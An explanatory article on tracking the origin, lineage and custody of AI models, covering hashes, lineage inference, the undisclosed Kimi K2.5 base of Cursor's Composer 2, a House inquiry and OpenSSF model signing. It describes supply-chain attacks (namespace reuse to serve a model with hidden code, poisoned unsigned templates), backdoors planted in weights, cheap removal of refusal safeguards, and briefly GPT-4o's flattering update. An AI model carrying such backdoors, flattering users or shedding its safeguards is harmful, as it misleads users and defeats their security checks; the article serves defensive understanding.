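# Provenance Tracking of AI Models for Security Assurance

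## What it means to track a trained model

Provenance tracking of AI models means recording, or working out afterwards, who made a trained model, which earlier models it derives from, and who has held it. In the art trade, a painting's provenance is its chain of owners, which helps show that the painting is genuine. Companies and governments want similar assurance about AI models because the central component of an AI product is often a file that someone else made. They would like this assurance without building a register of everyone who develops or runs a model.

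### A model as a file

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes a trained model as a pairing of code and weights, the very large set of numbers the model learns in training. The code is short and many models share it, so whoever holds the weights can copy, run and alter the model. A model with seven billion weights, a modest size today, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

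Someone who steals a model's weights takes an identical copy and leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The holder of a copy can rename the file and run it on any machine with enough memory. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, usually on a model hub such as Hugging Face. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access to the model's answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

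Most developers start from an existing model, called the base model, and alter its weights to produce a derivative. They may fine-tune the base (train it further on a smaller set of data), merge it with another model by combining their weights, prune it by deleting weights that matter little, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in early 2025, or 99.64 per cent of the total. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, transfers abilities but not weights, so a distilled model is not a derivative in this sense.

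### Origin, lineage and custody

In NIST's *provenance* entry, part of the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the term means the "chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system or component. Applied to a model, that covers three separate facts:

- Origin: who produced this particular set of weights, when, and by what training.
- Lineage: the chain of models from which the weights descend.
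- Custody: who has held a copy of the weights, where and when.

The meaning of "provenance" varies. In DCMI's vocabulary for describing library and archive holdings, the term *Provenance* covers only changes of ownership and custody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats lineage as one part of data provenance, which also includes ownership and legal rights. This wider sense suits models better, since a buyer may know exactly who sold a model but nothing about the models it was derived from.

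Custody of a model differs from custody of a painting, which has only one holder at a time. Thousands of people or organizations can hold the same weights at once, and each can make more copies. Nobody can compile a complete list of holders for an open-weight model.

Three kinds of event change these facts. In a transfer, another party gets a copy. In a migration, the same party moves the weights to another host, country or type of hardware. In a derivation, someone alters the weights. Migration is easy to overlook because it involves no new owner, but it is routine. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how companies that serve models to the public run them on rented accelerators, in shared data centres and across many regions. One act can be both a migration and a derivation, as when a company moves a model to smaller machines and quantizes it to fit.

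### One model in five steps

Suppose a Canadian laboratory trains a model from scratch, names it Heron and publishes the weights on a hub. A software company in Lyon downloads Heron, moves its copy to rented machines in Ireland, fine-tunes it on doctors' letters and calls the result Scribe. The company then quantizes Scribe, which shrinks the file from 15 gigabytes to a little over four and lets the model run on a laptop. Finally, it sells the smaller version inside a dictation program, which a hospital in Oslo installs on its own computers without seeing the name Heron anywhere on its screens.

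| Step | Event | What changes | Record that would capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Transfer to the hub and the public | Heron's origin goes on record; it has no ancestors; custody becomes open-ended | The laboratory's signature on the files; a model card |
| Download | Transfer | Custody: the company now holds a copy | The hub's download log; the company's note of the file's hash |
| Fine-tuning | Migration, then derivation | Custody gains a place, Ireland; Scribe has a new origin (the company) and one ancestor | Hosting and training logs; a model card that names Heron as base |
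| Quantization | Derivation | Lineage gains a second link; the holder stays the same | Conversion log; a new signature; a base-model entry |
| Sale | Transfer | Custody: the hospital holds a copy | An AI bill of materials; a delivery record |

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, data, software and services that make up an AI system. A model card is the page that describes a model on a hub. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can name a base model on the card, and the site then shows the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the base), a merge or a quantized version. Hugging Face also advises uploaders to publish quantized versions separately and link them to the original.

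No party in the story holds all of these records, and some of them may never exist. The base-model entry is optional, and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cite an earlier survey in which more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent. The company in Lyon never publishes Scribe, so it has no public card to fill in.

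The last step also depends on how the company delivers the product. If the company runs the dictation program on its own servers and the hospital sends recordings over the internet, the hospital never receives the weights. The sale is then not a transfer, and the hospital can examine only the program's output because it has no model file.

### Why a hash fails when the lineage is intact

A hash is a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, change the hash, according to Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, an early edition of the US government standard for such functions. One common method produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one page or fifteen gigabytes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check against the file's hash. If the laboratory signs Heron, the company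 in Lyon can confirm that its download matches the signed file bit for bit.

Hashes can also identify identical files that have different names. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports such a check on Pythia-2.8B, a research model published with many snapshots from its training. The files of one published version were byte-for-byte copies of another version's. They loaded normally and had the expected size, so nothing else revealed the error.

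The same sensitivity makes a hash useless for tracing descent. If a file differs from Heron in just one of seven billion weights, its hash is no more similar to Heron's than the hash of an unrelated file. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. Yet a fine-tuned model's weights may differ very little from the original's. Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, from those of three models fine-tuned from it, and the differences clustered tightly around zero. When they did the same with models from the Mistral family, which have almost the same architecture but were trained separately, the differences were much larger and had no such pattern.

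Quantization changes nearly every stored value, but the weights remain measurably similar to those of the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4.4-gigabyte quantized copy of Mistral-7B with its full-precision parent, using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of weights are in identical proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Comparing hashes would have shown a mismatch in both cases.

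### Records made at the time and inference made afterwards

Evidence about a model's history comes either from records made as it happens, in signatures, bills of materials and logs, or from an investigator's attempt to reconstruct it later from the model itself.

Good records hold facts that no later test of the model could recover, such as the date of a transfer or the country where someone kept a copy. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish a bill of materials, which lists what is in a product, from signed provenance, which resists tampering and also covers how the maker built the product. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives a working example from a project that further trained DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, on Ascend hardware. Each of five stages, from training to evaluation, writes a manifest. One copy goes into a central registry and another is stored beside the files it describes, so a later user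 can find the model's lineage even if the registry is offline.

The reliability of such a record depends on the honesty and diligence of whoever keeps it. Most of the documents a buyer would check first contain little detail. Casper and colleagues read the published documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading developers and found that none of it mentioned provenance methods, though they note that this does not prove the developers used none.

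Inferring a model's provenance requires no cooperation from its maker at the time. A white-box test examines the model's weights, while a black-box test uses only its answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a white-box test that compares patterns that training leaves in the weights. On small language models of about 30 million weights, the test separated every derivative from every independently trained or distilled model. It detects shared ancestry but cannot determine which model is the parent.

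It often matters which of two related models was derived from the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a chosen base model and then wants to check that the contractor used it. Licence terms and security flaws also pass only from parent to child. The paper's method doesn't need the weights and instead uses the probabilities a model assigns to given pieces of text. It picked the right parent 74 per cent of the time, against roughly 17 per cent by chance in a family of seven models. That result assumes the investigator has the actual training examples and knows every task the models could have learned, which is unlikely in a dispute between strangers.

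Inferring a model's origin yields a probability, which a determined opponent can work to lower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can circumvent these methods but that the methods are still informative in many cases. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation of copying as worse than a missed copy, and their tool does not name a parent when the estimated probability is between 50 and 90 per cent.

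None of this evidence, recorded or inferred, establishes that a model is safe. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) states that "Attribution is not a certificate of benign behavior." Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Such a model's card may correctly name its base model, but that doesn't make the model less dangerous. An undocumented model, such as one a hobbyist made to sort recipes, may be harmless. A buyer can use provenance to learn which known flaws to look for, but someone still has to test the model.

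### Four security questions

What provenance can help to answer is a narrower set of questions, and they need different evidence.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry document, notes that different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model is kept in storage between these stages. An insider with access to that storage could change a few weights without anyone noticing. A signed hash of the approved file reveals such a change, provided that the signing key is secure and someone checks the file against the hash.

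A signature helps very little in detecting an undisclosed base model. The company in Lyon can truthfully sign Scribe as its own product, and the signature will verify even if the company doesn't disclose the base model. To find out, the hospital needs an honest bill of materials or, failing that, a test of the model's weights or answers.

*Was the model stolen or leaked?* *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment, and a thief who takes them gets the model's abilities without doing the research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. A white-box test of a suspicious file might show that it descends from a closed-weight model, but not whether the holder stole it, received it from an employee or had a licence. Establishing that requires the developer's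 custody records. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sketches strict controls that could support such records, keeping each protected network that holds weights within one building and allowing large transfers out of it only on encrypted physical media.

*Did the model reach a party barred from having it?* This is nearly impossible to answer for an open-weight model, since anyone can download a copy and pass it on. For a closed-weight model, the answer depends on who holds the weights, on which machines and in which country, and the weights contain no record of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining the weights to a small number of known sites. A ban may also cover remote use, in which case the developer or host has to know who its customers are. Someone with the right file can detect a swapped model, and may be able to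 detect a hidden base model, without learning anything about the model's users. Detecting theft or forbidden access, however, requires records about people and machines, and as those records become more complete, they come closer to a register of everyone who runs a model.

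## Composer 2 and the base model its maker did not name

Anysphere, the American company behind the code editor Cursor, is a real counterpart to the invented company in Lyon that sold a dictation program without mentioning Heron. On 19 March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. SiliconANGLE reported in *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) that more than a million people used Cursor each day. Part of the model's appeal was its price of 50 cents per million input tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6.

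In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credits the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run", which it says provided a far stronger base for the training that followed. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and continued pretraining resumes that phase on an existing model. Cursor never names the existing model in the post. It had already released two Composer models, so a customer could easily have assumed that the company was building on its own work.

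### How the base became known

By the next day a developer had seen the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", the kind of name software uses to request a particular model from a server. "Kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The digits 0317 look like a date two days before the launch, and "fast" matches the quicker of the two versions that Cursor sold.

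Accounts differ on who discovered the base model. The Decoder, in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), credits Moonshot employees, who examined the model, while a later congressional report credits an independent developer. Both may be right if the developer noticed the name and Moonshot's staff then looked further.

Anysphere confirmed the finding within two days. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the launch post and promised to do better with the next model. Later in March, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described how the model was developed. The team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidate base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and running cost. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active at a time. The team continued its pretraining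 on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then updated all of its weights through large-scale reinforcement learning.

Composer 2 is therefore a derivative, though far more heavily altered than most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. At the launch, Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained the model exclusively on code. That could apply only to Cursor's own part of the training, and the technical report describes even that data as mostly code.

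An identifier is weak evidence because it is a label typed by an engineer and could be out of date or wrong. In this case, the company's admission settled the matter. If the engineers had called the model "composer-2-fast" on their servers, outsiders would not have had this clue. Anysphere keeps Composer 2's weights private, so outsiders could not have compared them with Kimi's either.

The configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a model from the Japanese internet company Rakuten, pointed to DeepSeek V3, another Chinese open-weight model. A configuration file lists a model's architecture and dimensions so that other software can load the weights, and developers normally publish it with the model. It is harder to disguise than a server name because the model will not load if the file misdescribes it. But two developers can train the same architecture separately, as the Mistral models in Wang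 and colleagues' comparison showed. An investigator can use the file to decide which base model to suspect, but needs a comparison of the weights or a statement from the developer to confirm it.

### A licence that asks for a label

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software, with one added provenance rule. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A user of the forum Hacker News copied out the rule when the model appeared. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the same wording, apart from the model's name, to Moonshot's Kimi K2 of July 2025.

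Cursor probably has far fewer users than the first limit, but it very likely exceeds the second, which is $20 million a month. Investors valued its maker, Anysphere, at $29.3 billion in November 2025, and a company of that value very likely earns more than that. On its face, the clause would therefore have required Cursor to display "Kimi K2.5" somewhere in its interface.

In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American firm that hosts models, under "an authorized commercial partnership". A licensor can agree to different terms with a paying customer, and such an agreement may have replaced the display rule. Neither Moonshot nor Sanger said in their statements whether it did.

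By Moonshot's account the use was authorised, but customers still did not know about it. A licence protects the licensor, who can waive a labelling rule without asking the people the label would have informed. The rule also applies only to large products, and Moonshot can enforce it only if it finds out which products use its model. If Moonshot's employees really had to examine Composer 2 to recognise their model, they had not learned of its use through the company's commercial agreement.

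### What three companies told Congress

Cursor's silence about its base model soon drew political attention. On 29 April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*). They wrote to Anysphere and to Airbnb, the home-rental platform, asking which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them, and what contact they had had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash, a food-delivery company, became the third case.

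The committees published their findings on 20 November. Much of the publicly known detail comes from press accounts, including Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which is based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

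DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one was so deeply embedded in a larger system that replacing it could take up to six months.

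According to IANS, in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, which is why outsiders find the use of Chinese models so hard to measure. The licences let a company download the weights for free. The company then pays for computing, and a bill from an American cloud provider looks much the same whichever model the company runs.

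Data from routers have a similar gap. A router is a service that passes a customer's requests on to whichever model the customer picks. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, an American router. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A company that hosts a model itself sends nothing through a router, so Airbnb's hundreds of thousands of daily tasks would not appear in OpenRouter's figures. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. The data could also overstate it, since OpenRouter's customers shop around among models and may be keener on cheap ones than American businesses as a whole.

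Download counts don't solve the problem either. By the committees' figures, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year on the leading hub for open models. But a download by a student who tries a model once counts as much as one by a company that copies the file to a thousand servers. All of these measures also identify models by name, so a count of requests by model would have listed Composer 2 as an American product.

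The three companies knew which models they ran and for what, and when the committees asked, they supplied this information in documents, written answers and briefings. The committees did not need to know anything about individual Airbnb guests or Cursor programmers. But they had to rely on the companies' candour, and they call their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The inquiry also took seven months, which is a long time to spend identifying a base model.

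### What "country of origin" could mean

The committees want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Asianet Newsable, in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*, writes that the Trump administration is reportedly considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Either policy would require deciding which models count as Chinese, and Composer 2 is hard to classify.

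Composer 2 is Chinese if judged by the descent of its weights. Nearly all of it started out as Kimi K2.5, except for a small set of extra layers that Cursor trained from scratch to make the model answer faster. This test is useful because an investigator who has the weights can check their descent, but no amount of further work on the model changes the answer. If an American company fine-tuned Composer 2, and a Canadian company fine-tuned the result, the last model would count as Chinese however little it resembled Kimi. Descent also ignores distillation. The committees allege that major Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is so, some of the ability that American products gained from Chinese weights originally came from American models.

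A second approach is to look at who did most of the training. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that roughly a quarter came from the base model and that Cursor did the rest. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, while others describe it as a quarter of all the computing. On either reading, Cursor, an American company, did most of the work.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models set a threshold of this kind. A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This is equivalent to the base model accounting for less than three-quarters of the total computing. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for one quarter of the total for Composer 2, Anysphere used three times as much computing as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. If Robinson's quarter refers to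 pretraining alone, Anysphere's later reinforcement learning raises that multiple further.

Robinson could be badly wrong without changing the result, because Anysphere would have passed the threshold even if the base had accounted for 70 per cent of the computing. There is very little to dispute about the amount of computing, though there might be some argument over whether a model specialised in code is general-purpose at all.

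The guideline determines who must give the regulator documentation, though, and was not designed to assign a model to a country. A government that used the threshold for that purpose would have to take the developers' word for both C and M, because the finished weights hold no record of how much computing produced them. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of influence. A developer who trains efficiently contributes a smaller share than a wasteful one whose model behaves the same way, and a flaw planted with a small amount of data would add almost nothing to the total.

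The simplest rule classifies a model by the country of its last developer. Composer 2 is American under this rule because Anysphere is American, as is SpaceX, which bought it in August 2026. Rakuten AI 3.0 is Japanese. An official needs only a company register to apply the rule. It is also the easiest rule to evade, since brief fine-tuning by a developer in the United States would make any Chinese model count as American.

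| Meaning of origin | Composer 2 | Evidence it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent of the weights | Chinese | The base model's name, or a test of the weights | One Chinese ancestor marks every later derivative |
| Larger share of training compute | American, on Anysphere's figure | Training records from both developers | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Place of the last developer | American | The company's address | Slight fine-tuning changes the answer |

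No single definition serves every purpose. A sanctions office that wants to stop money reaching Moonshot needs to know about contracts and payments, so the arrangement through Fireworks matters more to it than the weights do. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible will look for the last developer. For a buyer worried about hidden flaws, the relevant definition is descent from a base model, if flaws do pass from a base model to its derivatives.

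### Whether flaws pass from base to derivative

In the foreword to their report, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee write that others can adapt a model, rename it and put it into new products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". This claim is central to the case for tracking lineage, but the evidence for it is weaker than their wording suggests.

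The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business* (Enterprise DNA, 2026) mentions similar concerns from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, about vulnerabilities in code. Such a weakness would be serious in a product like Cursor, because the code its model writes ends up in customers' software. But these findings are about models as their Chinese developers released them. They apply to Composer 2 only if Kimi K2.5 had the weakness and it survived Cursor's later changes.

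An experiment by Cursor's own researchers gives some indirect support for that assumption. They continued the pretraining of a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of compute, then gave all three versions the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code before reinforcement learning, the more reward it earned afterward, so differences from an early stage of training lasted through the later ones. However, the experiment measured ability and compared only three versions of one model, so it is weak evidence on whether an unwanted habit would also last.

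Another of the committees' figures supports the opposite conclusion. Zhipu, also a Chinese developer, released an open-weight model that refused about 95 per cent of the harmful requests in one assessment. Reducing the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 per cent cost an estimated $4,400. The committees rightly present this as a danger, but it also shows that a later developer can cheaply remove a trait of the base model.

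The two results are consistent if a trait's survival depends on whether the later developer was trying to remove it. Whoever stripped Zhipu's safeguards knew what to train against, but developers can't target a flaw they don't know about. Cursor rewarded its model for correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, which would tend to suppress a general habit of writing bad code. But if a flaw appeared only when a prompt mentioned, say, a banned religious movement, ordinary coding tasks would seldom trigger it, so the training would seldom correct it. This argument is only about what is likely. Testing it would require finding such a flaw in a base model and then looking for it in the derivative, and none of the figures above comes from such a test.

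The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This risk is different because the attacker chose and ran the model. A bank would have been just as exposed if it had banned every Chinese model from its own systems or kept a record of its software's lineage.

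### Who runs the server

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, says that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, and much less on who made the model. Semafor, in *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, presents her view as possible reassurance for companies worried about their data reaching China. She is surely right about that worry. A file of weights does not send anything anywhere by itself, and the House committees concede that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

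Her argument applies less when the danger lies in what the model produces. A model that writes insecure code will do so whether its server is in Virginia or Hangzhou. The server's location also offers less protection when the model can act. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands and search the web, and the permissions an operator grants limit what such a model can do. Server ownership may well account for most of the risk in Airbnb's summaries of support calls, but perhaps half of the risk in a coding agent.

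Uren raises a different objection, calling the committees' account of the risk "a bit handwavy" because they warn of dangers that ordinary evaluations might miss, and the same warning could apply to any AI system from any country. He finds DoorDash's precautions reassuring. The company treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks the files against their hashes. The hash check would not catch a flaw that the original developer trained into the model. Treating the outputs as untrusted is the stronger defence because it does not depend on knowing where the model came from.

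Uren's criticism weakens the case for a ban more than the case for disclosure. An undetectable flaw justifies preferring one supplier to another only if there is reason to think one of them is more likely to have planted it. The committees believe Chinese developers are more likely to have done so because they answer to Beijing. A reasonable person can hold that judgement about motive and opportunity, but no examination of the weights has so far confirmed it in a product such as Composer 2.

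The wider debate has divided along similar lines. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* describes a letter in which 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX joined later, and SpaceX had an obvious interest as the buyer of Cursor. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the threats real and notes that the industry's letter does not mention China. It rejects both a ban and inaction. It thinks the most durable remedy is for the United States to go on the offensive against China's AI developers, while also building the evidence that government and industry need to manage the risks.

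If developers disclosed their base models, that evidence would be much easier to gather. Before 20 March, a bank that used Composer 2 had no reason to read published tests of Kimi K2.5. Afterwards, its security team could try the prompts that had exposed weaknesses in Kimi on Composer 2. The team needs only the name of the base model to do this, and Anysphere could have supplied it in a sentence without revealing anything about its customers.

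Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing geopolitical risk. It cannot remove Kimi from Composer 2 and keep the rest, because Cursor's own training consists of changes to Kimi's weights. Switching to a new base model would mean repeating that training, which Robinson estimated was three-quarters of the work.

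## The OpenSSF standard for signing model files

Knowing the name of a base model helps a buyer only if the name leads to the right files. A program that needs an open-weight model usually requests it from Hugging Face by publisher account and model name, then runs whatever files it receives. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed how a stranger could supply files under a trusted name. Both work for Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

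The weakness arose because Hugging Face made an account name available again after the publisher deleted the account. A stranger could register the name and upload a different model at the old address, and any program that still used that address would download the stranger's model.

If the publisher had deleted its models along with its account, users had some warning, because their downloads failed until the stranger took over the account name. If the publisher had first transferred its models to another account, for example after a merger, users had no warning. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address to the new one, so downloads kept working. But a newly registered account took priority over the redirect, so once the stranger registered the old name, the same requests fetched the stranger's files.

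Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and gained access to the environment where the service ran the model. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

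Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano mention no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. They advise users to request one fixed version of a model or to keep a vetted copy in their own storage. Both measures work well for files someone has already examined, but neither shows whether a new version comes from the same publisher, which a digital signature can show.

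### From a folder of files to a signed list

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it together. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that model hubs at the time gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. In June the group published the signature format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

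A published model is usually a folder. It holds the weights, often split across several files, together with a settings file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments the model reads. OMS covers the whole folder with one signature:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
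3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's secret key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the reasons for this design. Separate hashes let a computer process many files at once, which matters when a model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. They also let users check only the files they need. The signature is kept outside the model so that the developers of each model format don't have to add support for it.

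To verify a model, the user's software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and that it belongs to the publisher the user expects. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. The user has to specify the expected publisher, by identity or by certificate, because anyone can produce a valid signature. For example, a stranger who takes over an abandoned account can sign a replacement model, and a badge showing only "signed" would look the same as before.

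### One changed byte

Suppose the Canadian laboratory from the earlier example signs Heron as a folder of three files. Someone with access to a download server then changes one digit in the settings file. The company in Lyon downloads the folder and runs the check, which gives the results below. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
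|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (15 gigabytes) | 9f3a61c2 | 9f3a61c2 | Match |
| Tokenizer | 41d07be8 | 41d07be8 | Match |
| Settings | c85e20f7 | 17b9a4d3 | No match |

The laboratory's signature is valid because nobody has changed the manifest. The third hash doesn't match, so the whole model fails verification. The company can tell from the hash which file changed, but not what changed inside it.

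A more careful attacker would also put the new hash into the manifest, or replace the signature as well, but each of these changes would fail a different check.

| What the attacker does | Is the signature valid? | Is the signer the laboratory? | Do the files match the manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the settings file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also corrects the manifest | No | Not established | Yes |
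| Also signs the new manifest with another key | Yes | No | Yes |

The bottom row is the case of the abandoned account, and only the identity check catches it.

These checks protect only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates, small text files that format a user's message before it reaches the model. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. A cautious user should also reject any file that the manifest does not list.

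### Signing with a login instead of a long-lived key

A publisher who signs with an ordinary key has to keep it secret for years, and a thief who copies it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services, avoids this by giving each signature its own temporary key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the services as the default for signing models.

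The developer first logs in through an existing account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log. An automated training job can do the same under its own identity instead of a person's.

The certificate will have expired by the time most users download the model, so they need evidence that the developer signed while it was valid. The log supplies a signed timestamp and a proof that it contains the entry. The developer publishes this proof with the model, and users can check it at any later date.

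The log's structure makes it very difficult to alter the log unnoticed. Its software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries, the operator needs to supply only about log₂ *n* neighbouring hashes, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries. The user's computer can recompute the root from the entry and these hashes almost instantly.

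A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show a doctored one to a chosen victim. A public log rules out this "split-view" attack only if outsiders compare what they have seen, although Google (2025) writes that such a log makes the attack impossible. To support this comparison, logs can have independent witnesses sign the roots they observe. Transparency.dev, a project that develops software for such logs, warns that split views could go undetected if someone could forge the witnesses' signatures.

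The log also lets a publisher look for signatures made in its own name. If an employee signs an unauthorised model with the company's identity, the entry is public. The log does not prevent such signing, and the company will find out only if someone monitors the entries.

### Signed claims about how a model was made

An OMS signature on Composer 2 would have confirmed that the finished files had not changed since signing, but it would not have shown that the model was derived from Kimi. CoSAI distinguishes this kind of integrity claim from a provenance claim, which states what inputs and process produced a model, and from a property claim, such as a test score. A publisher can sign all three kinds of claim.

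SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a software industry specification for provenance claims. Under SLSA, the build platform, which turns source code into a finished program, signs a record of the inputs and how it built the program from them. This makes the record harder for an individual developer to falsify. In 2023 Google proposed treating training as a build, with the datasets and any base model as inputs and the weights as output. If researchers later found a flaw in a piece of training software, a company could look up which of its models were trained with it.

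The build platforms that supported SLSA at that time suited only training jobs that needed no specialised AI chips, which ruled out practically every large language model. Google also wrote that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and base models. Two years later, CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a planned addition to the OMS software.

An OMS signature can be combined with a record of the training run because OMS already uses a general format from the in-toto project. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a claim of a stated type about one or more files, which are identified by their hashes. The OMS manifest is one such statement, and a record of the training run could be another, tied to the same hashes.

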